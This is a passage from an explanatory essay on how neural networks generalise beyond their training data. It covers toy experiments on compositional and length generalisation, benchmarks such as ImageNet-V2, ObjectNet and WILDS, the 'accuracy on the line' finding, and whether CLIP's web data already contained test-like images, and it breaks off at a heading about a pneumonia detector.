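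Xu and colleagues proved a simplified case of this argument. In experiments on shortest paths and two other tasks, networks with a suitable structure predicted well on graphs with new sizes, shapes and road lengths. *Exactness at Inference* examines what a network can represent rather than what gradient descent converges to. On this account, ReLU networks succeed on linear targets because their straight pieces share the structure of the process that generated the data.

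This condition is hard to meet because it requires already knowing a good deal about the process. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right nonlinear step takes expertise or an extensive search. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also requires structure, and its guarantees depend on the smoothness of the surface on which the data lie and on the properties of the shift. None of these proofs covers an ordinary language model given a longer sum than those in its training data or an unfamiliar combination of instructions.

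### The rule people wanted

Arjovsky calls OOD generalisation unsolvable without assumptions about the task, and describes the research as a search for assumptions weak enough to hold in real problems and strong enough to be useful. The theorems above assume a small best joint error, a linear target, or contributions that add up. They also assume that each new input has a correct answer. The proofs represent this answer with a symbol, such as the target function g, but somebody has to decide what it is when the theorems are applied.

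The network that learned x² between −2 and 2 looked wrong when it output 28 at x = 10 only because the example stipulated that squaring was the intended rule. Statisticians often use a penalty called the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows in a straight line for large ones, so that a few extreme measurements don't dominate the result. One version equals x² between −2 and 2, and 4x − 4 above 2. If the designers had wanted that penalty, the right output at 10 would be 36. A ReLU network that left the point (2, 4) with slope 4 would then be exactly right, and a network of squaring units that output 100 would be badly wrong. The training examples and everything Xu and colleagues prove about the two networks are the same whichever rule the designers intended.

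## Experiments with small networks and known rules

Experimenters can choose the intended rule for a real network, as in the squaring example. They generate every training example from that rule and decide exactly which cases to leave out. "Beyond the training data" then means the cases they left out, and an answer is wrong if it doesn't follow their rule.

The simplest design is a grid, with, for example, five car models as rows and five viewpoints as columns. Researchers train a network on images from some of the cells and test it on the others. If every car and every viewpoint appears somewhere in training, a failure on the other cells can't be due to an unfamiliar car or angle, because only the combination is new. Such experiments measure agreement with the designers' rule, not with the answers people would give.

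### Familiar cars from new angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, asked whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side and also report the viewpoint. They rendered realistic street scenes with five car models and divided the viewpoints into five bins of 18 degrees, making 25 combinations. They excluded five of these from training, one for each model and each viewpoint. They then trained networks on varying numbers of the other 20 combinations, always with 3,400 images in total, so each combination had 340 images when they used ten combinations and 170 when they used twenty.

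Training on more combinations, with the total number of images held fixed, substantially raised accuracy on the held-out combinations. Accuracy on new images of the combinations used in training fell somewhat, because each combination had fewer examples. The same pattern appeared with photographs of toy vehicles (six categories, six angles, 70,000 training images) and with handwritten digits in nine positions or nine sizes. An in-distribution test alone would have made the more varied training set look worse.

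The improvement may have occurred only because adding combinations to the training set brought in some that were closer in angle to the held-out ones. To test this, Madan and colleagues started with the viewpoints nearest to the held-out ones and added more and more distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose.

The networks had to name both the car and the viewpoint. Some used shared layers that split only at the end, and others were two separate networks, one for each task. The shared design did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations of car and viewpoint, but the separate design did much better on held-out combinations in all five convolutional architectures. Size does not explain this advantage, since a separate pair still did much better than an enlarged shared network with eight times as many units.

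Madan and colleagues attribute the difference to specialised units. A unit that helps to name the car should respond to the Thunderbird from any angle, and a unit that helps to name the viewpoint should respond to a side view of any car. No unit can do both. They scored each unit on two measures, after scaling its activity to lie between 0 and 1:

- Selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average activity for its preferred car model and b its average for the others.
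- Invariance is 1 minus the difference between the unit's highest and lowest activity for that preferred model across viewpoints.

The specialisation score is the square root of the product of selectivity and invariance. Suppose a unit's activity averages 0.9 for Thunderbirds and 0.1 for other cars, and its activity for Thunderbirds ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 as the angle changes. Its selectivity and invariance are both 0.8, so its specialisation score is also 0.8. If its activity for Thunderbirds instead ranged from 0 to 1, its invariance and specialisation score would both be 0.

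Specialisation scores and accuracy on held-out combinations were both higher in the separate networks, and both rose with the number of combinations. This is a correlation, so specialised units could be a by-product of whatever makes a network generalise well.

In a control experiment with digits in nine positions, recognition of digits in unseen digit-position combinations fell to the baseline without the network's final pooling step. This step summarises each feature over the whole image, so the feature's position matters less. Geirhos and colleagues had expected a convolutional network's sliding filters to prevent the location shortcut seen with the stars and moons, but in this experiment the filters alone were not enough.

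### Words that always play the same role

Networks can also use a word's role in a sequence as a shortcut. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to continue patterns of arbitrary words. Each prompt contains one complete example of an ABA or ABB rule, then the first two words of a new example. After "cup dog cup, sun hat" the answer is "sun", and after "cup dog dog, sun hat" it is "hat". Most of the networks were transformers, the type of network used in current language models, and were the same size as the early model GPT-2 Small.

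In the fully biased version of the task, half of the vocabulary occurred only as A and the other half only as B. At least two rules fit this training data. A network can check whether the third word matches the first or the second, as intended. Or it can memorise which words are A-words, and repeat the fourth word of the prompt when the third is an A-word and the fifth word otherwise. For the test, Li and Webb swapped the two halves. The intended rule still works after the swap, but the memorised list gives the wrong answer every time.

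On ordinary test prompts, accuracy was near the maximum at every level of bias. On the swapped prompts, with a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained on the unbiased version still generalised well, but those trained on the fully biased version failed. With a much larger vocabulary, networks generalised well even after fully biased training.

The larger vocabulary probably made the shortcut harder to learn, although the shortcut still fitted every training example. To use it, a network has to memorise the role of each word separately, which is much harder for 10,000 words than for 100, whereas comparing two words is the same operation for a vocabulary of any size.

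Li and Webb also tested whether the networks represented the rule separately from the words. They recorded the average internal activity at the third word for ABA examples and for ABB examples. On new prompts, they subtracted one average from this activity and added the other, without changing any words. If the network has a general representation of the rule, it should then answer as if the other rule applied. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this happened. In the unbiased task, it was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With the 100-word vocabulary, training on ten rules instead of two raised it from 5% to 95%.

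This is stronger evidence of a mechanism than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the internal activity and observed the effect. It also shows that accuracy can reveal little about how a network solves a task. The 100-word networks answered new prompts correctly even though their flip rate was only 5%, so they were apparently solving the task in some other way. When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate eventually rose sharply.

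The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer, and finally its attention mechanism, which lets the network relate each word to the others. Even the plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%. They conclude that data diversity is the main factor.

That seems to conflict with the large advantage of separate networks for cars. This may be because Li and Webb compared most of their architectures using 10,000 words, where the data already favoured the intended rule, whereas Madan and colleagues never showed a car from more than four of the five viewpoints. Architecture may matter most when the data leave several rules about equally easy to learn. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

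### Following instructions made of familiar words

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether recurrent networks, which read their input one word at a time, can do the same. Their SCAN dataset contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means a left turn and a jump, and "jump thrice" means three jumps.

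When the researchers held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Another network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. The researchers then split the commands by the length of their action sequences, training on those with up to 22 actions and testing on those with 24 to 48. The best network's average accuracy was 20.8%. Part of the problem was that networks ended sequences at the wrong point, since accuracy rose to 60.2% when the researchers supplied the correct length.

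Early attempts to fix such failures often changed the architecture. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network that handles syntax and word meaning separately. It did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer but changed how it was trained. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on a long series of small tasks, each with its own word meanings. In each task, the network receives some study examples and a new instruction to carry out. Because "jump" may mean different things in different tasks, the network has to infer its meaning from the study examples rather than memorise it.

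On SCAN, this almost eliminated some kinds of failure. The table shows accuracy on the held-out commands.

| Commands held out of training | Standard training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" in combination with other words | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| "Around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| "Opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |

On the split by length, however, the meta-trained network got every command wrong.

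Lake and Baroni also compared a meta-trained network with 25 people. The instructions were in an invented language whose words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue, then "dax fep" might mean red red red, "wif blicket dax" green red green, and "dax kiki lug" blue red. After 14 study examples, people gave exactly the answer the rules required in 80.7% of cases, and the network did so in 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the study examples, people were correct in 72.5% of cases and the network in 77.8%.

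These scores are close partly because the researchers deliberately mixed wrong answers into the network's training, at about the rate and of the kinds that people produced. The network also tended to be less accurate on the instructions where people were less accurate (r = 0.788 across the ten test instructions), which is better evidence of similarity. Their errors were less alike. Translating each word into exactly one circle, as if no word were an operation, made up 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's.

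### Re-testing the meta-trained network

Whether these test instructions count as out-of-distribution depends on which training data we compare them with. They differ from the study examples in the same task, but the whole task, including its examples and instructions, closely resembles thousands of tasks the network practised on. Lake and Baroni say the method works when a new task is in-distribution relative to the practice tasks. They also report that their best network inferred some rules it had not practised, so the boundary was not entirely clear.

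Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a network on rules that repeat a circle n times. In training, n had always been between 2 and 8, and the network couldn't learn to repeat a circle nine times or just once. A new network trained without any rules of length four did not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times, although its training included both shorter and longer rules.

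They also found failures with rules the network was supposed to have learned. They took the invented language from the human experiment, generated 100 new instructions, and tried each with every assignment of colours to words. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25. The language's rules treat green and yellow the same, but on one instruction the network's accuracy was 62% when green was the colour that had appeared only on its own in the study examples, and 16% when yellow was.

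Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained their own copy of the network and got 95.2% on the standard test. But 178 of the 200 test languages combined rule forms that had already occurred together in training, and most instructions were short. Accuracy fell from 98.4% for two-word instructions to 64.5% for eight-word ones, the longest in training. It was 16.3% for nine words and below 1% for ten or more. Accuracy was between 13% and 45% for rules of an unfamiliar form, such as one with three arguments.

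Their most telling test used inputs within the range of the training data. It involved two operations, f and g, where f reverses the order of its arguments and g preserves it. The network could reproduce all its training examples, which included each operation alone and the two combined. But in one version of the test, it failed on every instruction that used f, then g, then f again. Most of its wrong answers were what f, f, f would have produced. When the researchers asked about the inner part and the outer operation separately, it got both right 98.8% of the time.

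This is a more serious objection than the failures at nine words or nine repetitions, which Lake and Baroni's own account predicts. Here every word, length and type of rule was familiar. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines structures from its training rather than inferring the rules. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended the training method to spatial puzzles and provides related evidence. According to Willkomm and colleagues, removing the examples of two-step combinations from that training cut accuracy on three-step combinations from 87% to 21%.

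These results do not establish that people would do better. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that they would. That seems safe to assume for repeating a circle four times after seeing examples with three and five repetitions. It is less obvious for a chain of three reversals and non-reversals, since people departed from the rules in about a fifth of cases on the original test. Willkomm and colleagues note that human performance on their rule-form and composition tests is unknown.

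### Adding longer numbers

Networks had trouble with length in nearly all of these experiments, so some researchers study it alone. Addition is convenient for this because its rule is undisputed and one short procedure works for numbers of any length. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

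Kuo and colleagues compared standard transformers, with 3 or 60 layers, to looped transformers, which pass the input repeatedly through the same small block of layers. The standard transformers learned the short sums, but their accuracy dropped sharply on sums longer than those in training. Looping suits addition because the same step repeats for every digit. The provable cases of extrapolation also relied on a structure that matched the task.

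The best looped networks stayed accurate on much longer sums, but others with the same design and similar accuracy on short sums became far less accurate soon after 20 digits. When the number of passes equalled the number of digits, the standard deviation of accuracy on long sums across training runs was 12.2 percentage points. For the standard transformers it was below 1 point, because they all did badly. The runs differed only by chance, in things such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Holding either of these constant did not remove the variation.

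Kuo and colleagues trace the problem to a correlation in the training procedure. If a 12-digit sum always gets 12 passes, a network can learn a computation that is right after 12 passes and wrong after 11 or 13. They therefore varied the number of passes at random by up to five in either direction. Results became much more consistent between runs, and typical accuracy on long sums rose. Varying the number by up to ten also gave consistent results, but accuracy fell again, so consistency doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the right procedure.

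Their main measure is generous because it picks the best number of passes by checking against the correct answer, which a user would not have. A high score therefore means that the network produces the right answer at some point, but not that it can stop there. Random variation in training narrowed the gap between this measure and the accuracy of a practical stopping rule.

Training on other tasks can also help. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition did poorly on numbers longer than those in their training data. When they were also trained on related tasks with longer inputs, they could often add numbers as long as those inputs, even though their training included no sums of that length.

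### People in unfamiliar regions

Comparing networks with people is only fair if people can generalise beyond their own training data, and they often can't. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment by Casale and colleagues (2012). In this kind of experiment, people learn to sort stimuli into two categories, for example lines that differ in length and slope. They are then tested on stimuli from a region they have not seen, such as even shorter and steeper lines, while the boundary between the categories stays the same.

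The result depended on whether people could put the boundary into words, which is usually possible when a single feature decides the category, as in "long lines are B". People applied a rule of this kind successfully in the new region, but their learning did not transfer when the boundary was hard to describe. Other researchers found the same lack of transfer in macaques and pigeons. Psychologists disagree about whether people have two separate learning systems, but several studies have found differences of this kind.

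So a person without an explicit rule can, like the networks above, do well within the range of the training examples and fail outside it. Lake and Baroni's invented language favoured people because a rule such as "repeat it three times" is easy to put into words. People and networks might compare very differently on a task with no rule that people can state.

People also share preferences that no example has taught them. Lake and Baroni gave 29 other participants seven instructions in an unknown language, with no study examples, and asked for plausible guesses. The task had no intended rule, but 17 of them answered in the same way, giving each word its own colour and keeping the circles in the order of the words. Such preferences can mislead as well as help. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* concludes from people's failures that they prefer simple ways of generalising even when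 these are not ideal, and that AI systems often generalise better than people and sometimes worse.

### Conditions for success, and the limits of toy rules

Only some kinds of variety in the training data helped in most of these experiments. More car-viewpoint combinations made it harder for a network to tie a car to one angle, and a larger vocabulary made it harder to memorise each word's role, so both worked against a particular shortcut. Simply evening out the training data can backfire. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all rule lengths from two to eight equally common, the network had trouble generalising at all.

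Architecture helped when it built in something the designers already knew about the rule. Pooling suits a digit whose identity does not depend on its position, and looping suits a sum that repeats one step. Neither guarantees success; some looped networks, for example, collapsed. Training can also penalise a shortcut, by changing what "jump" means from one task to the next or by varying the number of passes, but only after somebody has noticed the shortcut.

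All this is much easier when the rule can be written in one line. For cow photographs, nobody can list all the combinations of breed, pose, light and background that a training set lacks. The training text of large language models is so broad that it is hard to say what it lacks. Li and Webb say it is unclear how the learning they observed would unfold in large models trained on mixed data.

Both failures and successes in toy experiments can mislead. The meta-trained network had about 1.4 million parameters and was trained only on invented words and coloured circles, so its failures are weak evidence about what a large model can't do. The successes are also easier than they look, because the experimenters had usually built the shortcut themselves or knew where to look for it, while a collection of cow photographs may contain dozens of shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

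## Benchmarks and field reports of change in the real world

Researchers can look for unnoticed shortcuts by testing networks on data that changed for ordinary reasons, such as photographs taken in another year, house or hospital. In these tests, the experimenter no longer chooses the intended rule. People who labelled the data usually supply the correct answers, so most of these tests measure agreement with the answer people would give.

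### ImageNet, collected a second time

The main ImageNet test has 1,000 classes, and by 2019 researchers had been comparing networks on the same test images for almost ten years. High scores might therefore have meant only that researchers had tuned their networks to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by collecting a new test set in the same way as the old one. They returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr and took images uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to pick out the images that showed a given class, using instructions close to the original ones. The new test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images. They also made a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR.

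Every network was less accurate on the new images. On ImageNet, the best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points.

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point. Later networks lost slightly less than earlier ones, whereas over-tuning should have made them lose more, because their designers had had more opportunity to tune them to the old images. The new accuracy was about 1.11 × the old accuracy − 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues admit that tuning could still have lowered every network's score by the same amount, but they suspected that the images were the cause.

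Their main evidence is the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels:

| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |

The 14-point spread is about as large as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks designed after AlexNet, so a fairly small choice about which photographs to keep mattered about as much as years of work on the networks.

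The third set became the standard ImageNet-V2, because the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching was flawed because an estimate from about ten workers is noisy. An image that 60% of all workers would pick can easily get seven votes out of ten, and a raw pool from Flickr contains many mediocre images that can be overrated in this way. If researchers match on the noisy estimate, the new images are less typical of their classes than the old ones. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for this bias, they could explain all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

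Scoring also affects measured accuracy. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two valid labels for 24% of the ImageNet-V2 images and more than two for another 24%, but the usual test accepts only one. If a photograph shows a monitor on a desk and the official label is "desk", the answer "monitor" is marked wrong, though most people would accept it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the larger number of multi-label images in ImageNet-V2. This explanation may overlap with the one from Engstrom and colleagues, since workers could well be less likely to select a cluttered picture.

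Most of the famous drop in accuracy probably comes from how people chose and scored the images. It still matters because, on CIFAR-10, the new images were harder for networks but not noticeably harder for humans. Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new images, even among those that were hardest for the networks.

### Chairs on their sides

ImageNet-V2 was designed to keep everything the same as in the original ImageNet, whereas ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately departs from how people usually photograph objects to share online. Those photographs tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong, and a network can learn to rely on all three.

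Barbu and colleagues asked thousands of Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app assigned each worker an object, one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The worker then lined the object up with a box drawn on the phone's screen. The app almost never showed a picture of the object, so as not to suggest a particular kind of chair or teapot. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. (Almost a quarter of the submissions were photographs of screens, from workers who didn't have the object.)

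On the 113 of these classes that ImageNet includes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse than they did on ImageNet. The objects were mostly centred and unobstructed, which should have made them easy to recognise.

*Contemplating real-world object classification*, a 2021 critique, offers a partly different explanation: ObjectNet's images show whole scenes, while networks trained on ImageNet had learned from pictures of individual objects. Finding a teapot in a kitchen is a different task from naming one that fills the frame, so the drop may combine the effects of unusual poses and a change of task. Some shortcuts also remain in ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues note that some kinds of object still tend to have certain colours, and that everything in the collection is a movable household item.

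Current image models do much better on both tests. Huang, Hu and colleagues tested several on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 in *IronViT* (September 2026). The table also includes the best ImageNet model from the 2019 study and a larger model from *Perception Encoder* (2025).

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| C-RADIOv4 | 81.1% | 75.1% | 6.1 |
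| SigLIP 2 | 83.8% | 77.8% | 6.1 |
| Perception Encoder, large | 83.6% | 77.9% | 5.7 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 80.2% | 5.2 |

The drop has roughly halved, although accuracy on the original test is hardly any higher. The change is greater on ObjectNet, where the huge drop of 2019 was specific to the networks of that time. The largest Perception Encoder gets 88.2% on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, which is above its own ImageNet score, and 79.0% on all 313 classes.

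But unlike the older models, these newer ones can classify images without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They learned from web images and captions, and they choose the class whose name best fits the picture. The original ImageNet isn't an in-distribution test for them either, so a small difference between the two scores no longer measures how much accuracy they lose outside their training distribution.

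### Other cameras, hospitals and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from fields where specialists already struggle with changing data. Some test the network on new sources, such as cameras not used in training. Others test it on groups that did appear in training and report the result for the group where it does worst. The table shows results on six of the ten datasets for networks trained in the ordinary way.

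| Task | What changes | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in an automatic camera's photograph | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumour tissue on a slide | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find heads of wheat in a field | New regions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Judge whether an online comment is toxic | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
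| Identify land use from a satellite image | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Predict the next piece of a computer program | New software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The animal scores are F1 scores, which account for both missed animals and false alarms, averaged so that rare species count as much as common ones. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

Some of these gaps could arise even if the networks had no trouble with unfamiliar data. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder for any network to count. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a mixture that included data from the new regions, and tested both on images from those regions. The second network scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, a difference that comes from what the first network had not seen. Ideally every test would work this way, but it requires a lot of labelled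 data from the new source, so for some tasks the researchers used the ordinary comparison.

We can't use WILDS to estimate how often real-world change causes harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out other shifts they had examined that made little difference, including changes of location in object recognition for driving and changes of year in judging online reviews. A benchmark for developing better methods needs hard cases, but someone who reads only the table will think that every change of source causes a large drop.

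### The accuracy line

Close relations like the one between old and new ImageNet scores are common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on an in-distribution test on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on an OOD test on the vertical axis.

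They also stretched both axes with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose a shift lowers every model's accuracy by 0.5 on this scale. A model with 84.1% falls to 69.1%, while one with 97.7% falls only to 93.3%. The losses are 15.0 and 4.4 percentage points, but on the stretched axes both models lie on the same straight line.

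For many pairs of tests, the points were close to such a line. Across 219 models, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy. For satellite images, the figure was 98.4%. Increasing a model's size, training time or amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line, but rarely off it.

This is more than the theory of Ben-David and colleagues would lead us to expect. Their bound only limits how far the two errors can differ, so it allows accurate predictions only if they are nearly equal. Here the accuracies differ a lot, but we can still use the line to predict one from the other.

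Recht and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a line might appear. Each image has a difficulty and each network a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the skill minus the difficulty. If the new images are harder by the same amount for every network, the accuracy of all the networks falls together. The model would fail if different images were hard for different networks, for example because the networks relied on different shortcuts.

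Miller and colleagues analyse another simple case, in which two classes form round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a given classifier uses to separate the classes, so the push hardly affects its accuracy. Plotting accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it, both on the probit scale, therefore gives approximately a line through the origin with slope α/γ. If the clouds move closer together, with α = 0.7, and their spread stays the same, an accuracy of 97.7% (2.0 on the probit scale) becomes 91.9% (1.4). But the argument assumes that the direction of the push is independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a much more harmful direction, and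 a model whose earlier training contained information about the shift can do better than the line predicts.

### Where the line breaks

On the tumour slides from WILDS, accuracy at familiar hospitals has no clear linear relationship with accuracy at a new hospital. Among models with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, the same as guessing. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, but data augmentation, a standard technique that randomly alters the training images, reduced it considerably.

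Some artificial shifts also broke the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, a line explained 93%, consistent with their theory.

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with coloured digits in which the colour was a shortcut and some of the training labels were wrong. Models that did better in-distribution also did better out-of-distribution when few labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. This reversal appeared when the models had fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and it went away when the researchers stopped training earlier. Real datasets contain both wrong labels and shortcuts, so choosing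 the model with the best in-distribution score isn't always safe.

Training on other data first can also change the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data. On camera-trap photographs of animals, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the camera-trap photographs. Miller and colleagues guess that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helped with the new cameras. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly above, training on ImageNet first improved accuracy but left the models on the same line.

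The models in the 2026 comparison score well above the old line from Recht and colleagues, which relates accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The large Perception Encoder got 83.6% on ImageNet, which corresponds to 72.6% on ImageNet-V2 by their formula, but it got 77.9%.

A line also doesn't show how well a network does on the groups within each test. Suppose 95% of the cows in a test stand on grass and 5% on a beach. One network recognises 98% of the cows on grass and 20% of those on the beach, which gives it 94.1% overall. Another recognises 95% and 70%, which gives it 93.8% overall. The first scores slightly higher, and would do so on any new test with the same mix, but the second is the better choice for a farmer whose cows are often on the beach. The toxic-comment result in WILDS is a real example, with accuracy of 92.2% on average and 56.0% for the worst group.

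Predicting such failures without labels is hard. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its outputs alone. The methods failed on datasets whose groups came from a strong link between the class and an irrelevant feature, such as cows and grass. They worked reasonably well when the researchers formed groups by class alone, without such a link. The shortcut seems to make the methods fail, which is unfortunate because users would want to detect a network that confidently relies on one.

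Large general-purpose models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, at least on artificial puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested some on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws and folded shapes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 92.6% on the in-distribution version and 80.6% on the OOD version. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 87.6% and 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 71.3% and 48.7%. The best model lost the least. But none of them had been trained on the benchmark's own training puzzles, so the "in-distribution" puzzles weren't necessarily more familiar to them, and the OOD puzzles may just be harder.

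### Do special training methods help?

If a network fails because it relied on background grass, one remedy is to give the training procedure the source of each photograph. Researchers have proposed many such methods for domain generalisation, which means training a network on data from several sources so that it performs well on data from a new one.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that researchers had tested domain generalisation methods under inconsistent conditions. They built DomainBed, a common test suite of seven datasets and nine methods. When they implemented the methods carefully, ordinary training, which lowers the average loss over all the examples, did as well as the best specialised methods.

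The results depended heavily on how researchers chose the final network. They have to pick settings, such as how fast the parameters change and when to stop training. Picking the settings that do best on the new source gives a good score but uses labelled data that a real user wouldn't have. Picking those that do best on the training sources is fair but may favour a network that relies on a shortcut. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high accuracy on held-back data from the training sources often did badly on the new source, and attributes this to misleading correlations in the held-back data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing the final network.

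WILDS gives similar results on more realistic data. One method it tests, invariant risk minimisation, follows Arjovsky's idea of using the differences between sources to separate the cow from the grass. On photos of animals from new cameras, it scored 15.1, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training, although in theory it is well suited to the problem. CORAL, which makes a network's internal features statistically similar across sources, scored 32.8 on the same photos but did worse than ordinary training on most other tasks.

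The exception was toxic comments, where a method called Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0% by concentrating training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This problem is easier in one respect, because every group in the test also appears in training and somebody has already identified the groups. Group DRO relies on those groups, so it doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

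Since 2020, the most visible progress on photographs has come from models trained on far more varied images. The largest Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion images with captions. It also differs from earlier networks in size and design, so its scores alone don't prove that the data caused the improvement.

### Has the web already shown them the test?

CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a common space, did far better than earlier networks on sketches, paintings and other OOD tests for ImageNet, which started a dispute about why. One explanation is that learning from captions produces more general rules. Another is that CLIP was trained on images from the web, which is full of sketches, so a sketch of a dog is not OOD for it.

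*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second explanation by removing training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. Networks trained on the rest lost little accuracy and still did far better on the OOD tests than ImageNet networks of comparable performance, so CLIP's results did not come simply from having seen near-copies of the test images.

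*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested CLIP networks trained without renditions, such as drawings and paintings. The researchers filtered LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, to leave only natural photographs, and compared networks trained on these with networks trained on equally many unfiltered images. The networks trained only on photographs were much less accurate on renditions, and this held for training sets of different sizes. Somewhere between 8% and 14% of the unfiltered images were renditions, which was evidently enough for the networks to recognise renditions much better. Replacing 13 or 16 million photographs with renditions had little effect on how well the networks recognised natural photographs.

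The two results are consistent. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without having seen a very similar sketch, but it needs to have seen sketches. Similarly, networks in the grid experiments with cars and viewpoints could handle new combinations once they had seen enough other combinations of the same parts. It seems that CLIP generalises well within a very wide range of styles, and that the original test scores exaggerated its ability to go beyond them.

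If a model has trained on sketches, its score on a sketch benchmark is poor evidence of how it will handle a kind of image the web doesn't contain, such as the output of a new medical scanner. This hardly matters to someone who wants software that recognises sketches, because training on sketches is a good way to get it. But old benchmarks become even poorer evidence about new kinds of images as training sets grow. Barbu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2019 by putting a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet image, so that anyone could check whether the images had ended up in a training set.

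### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

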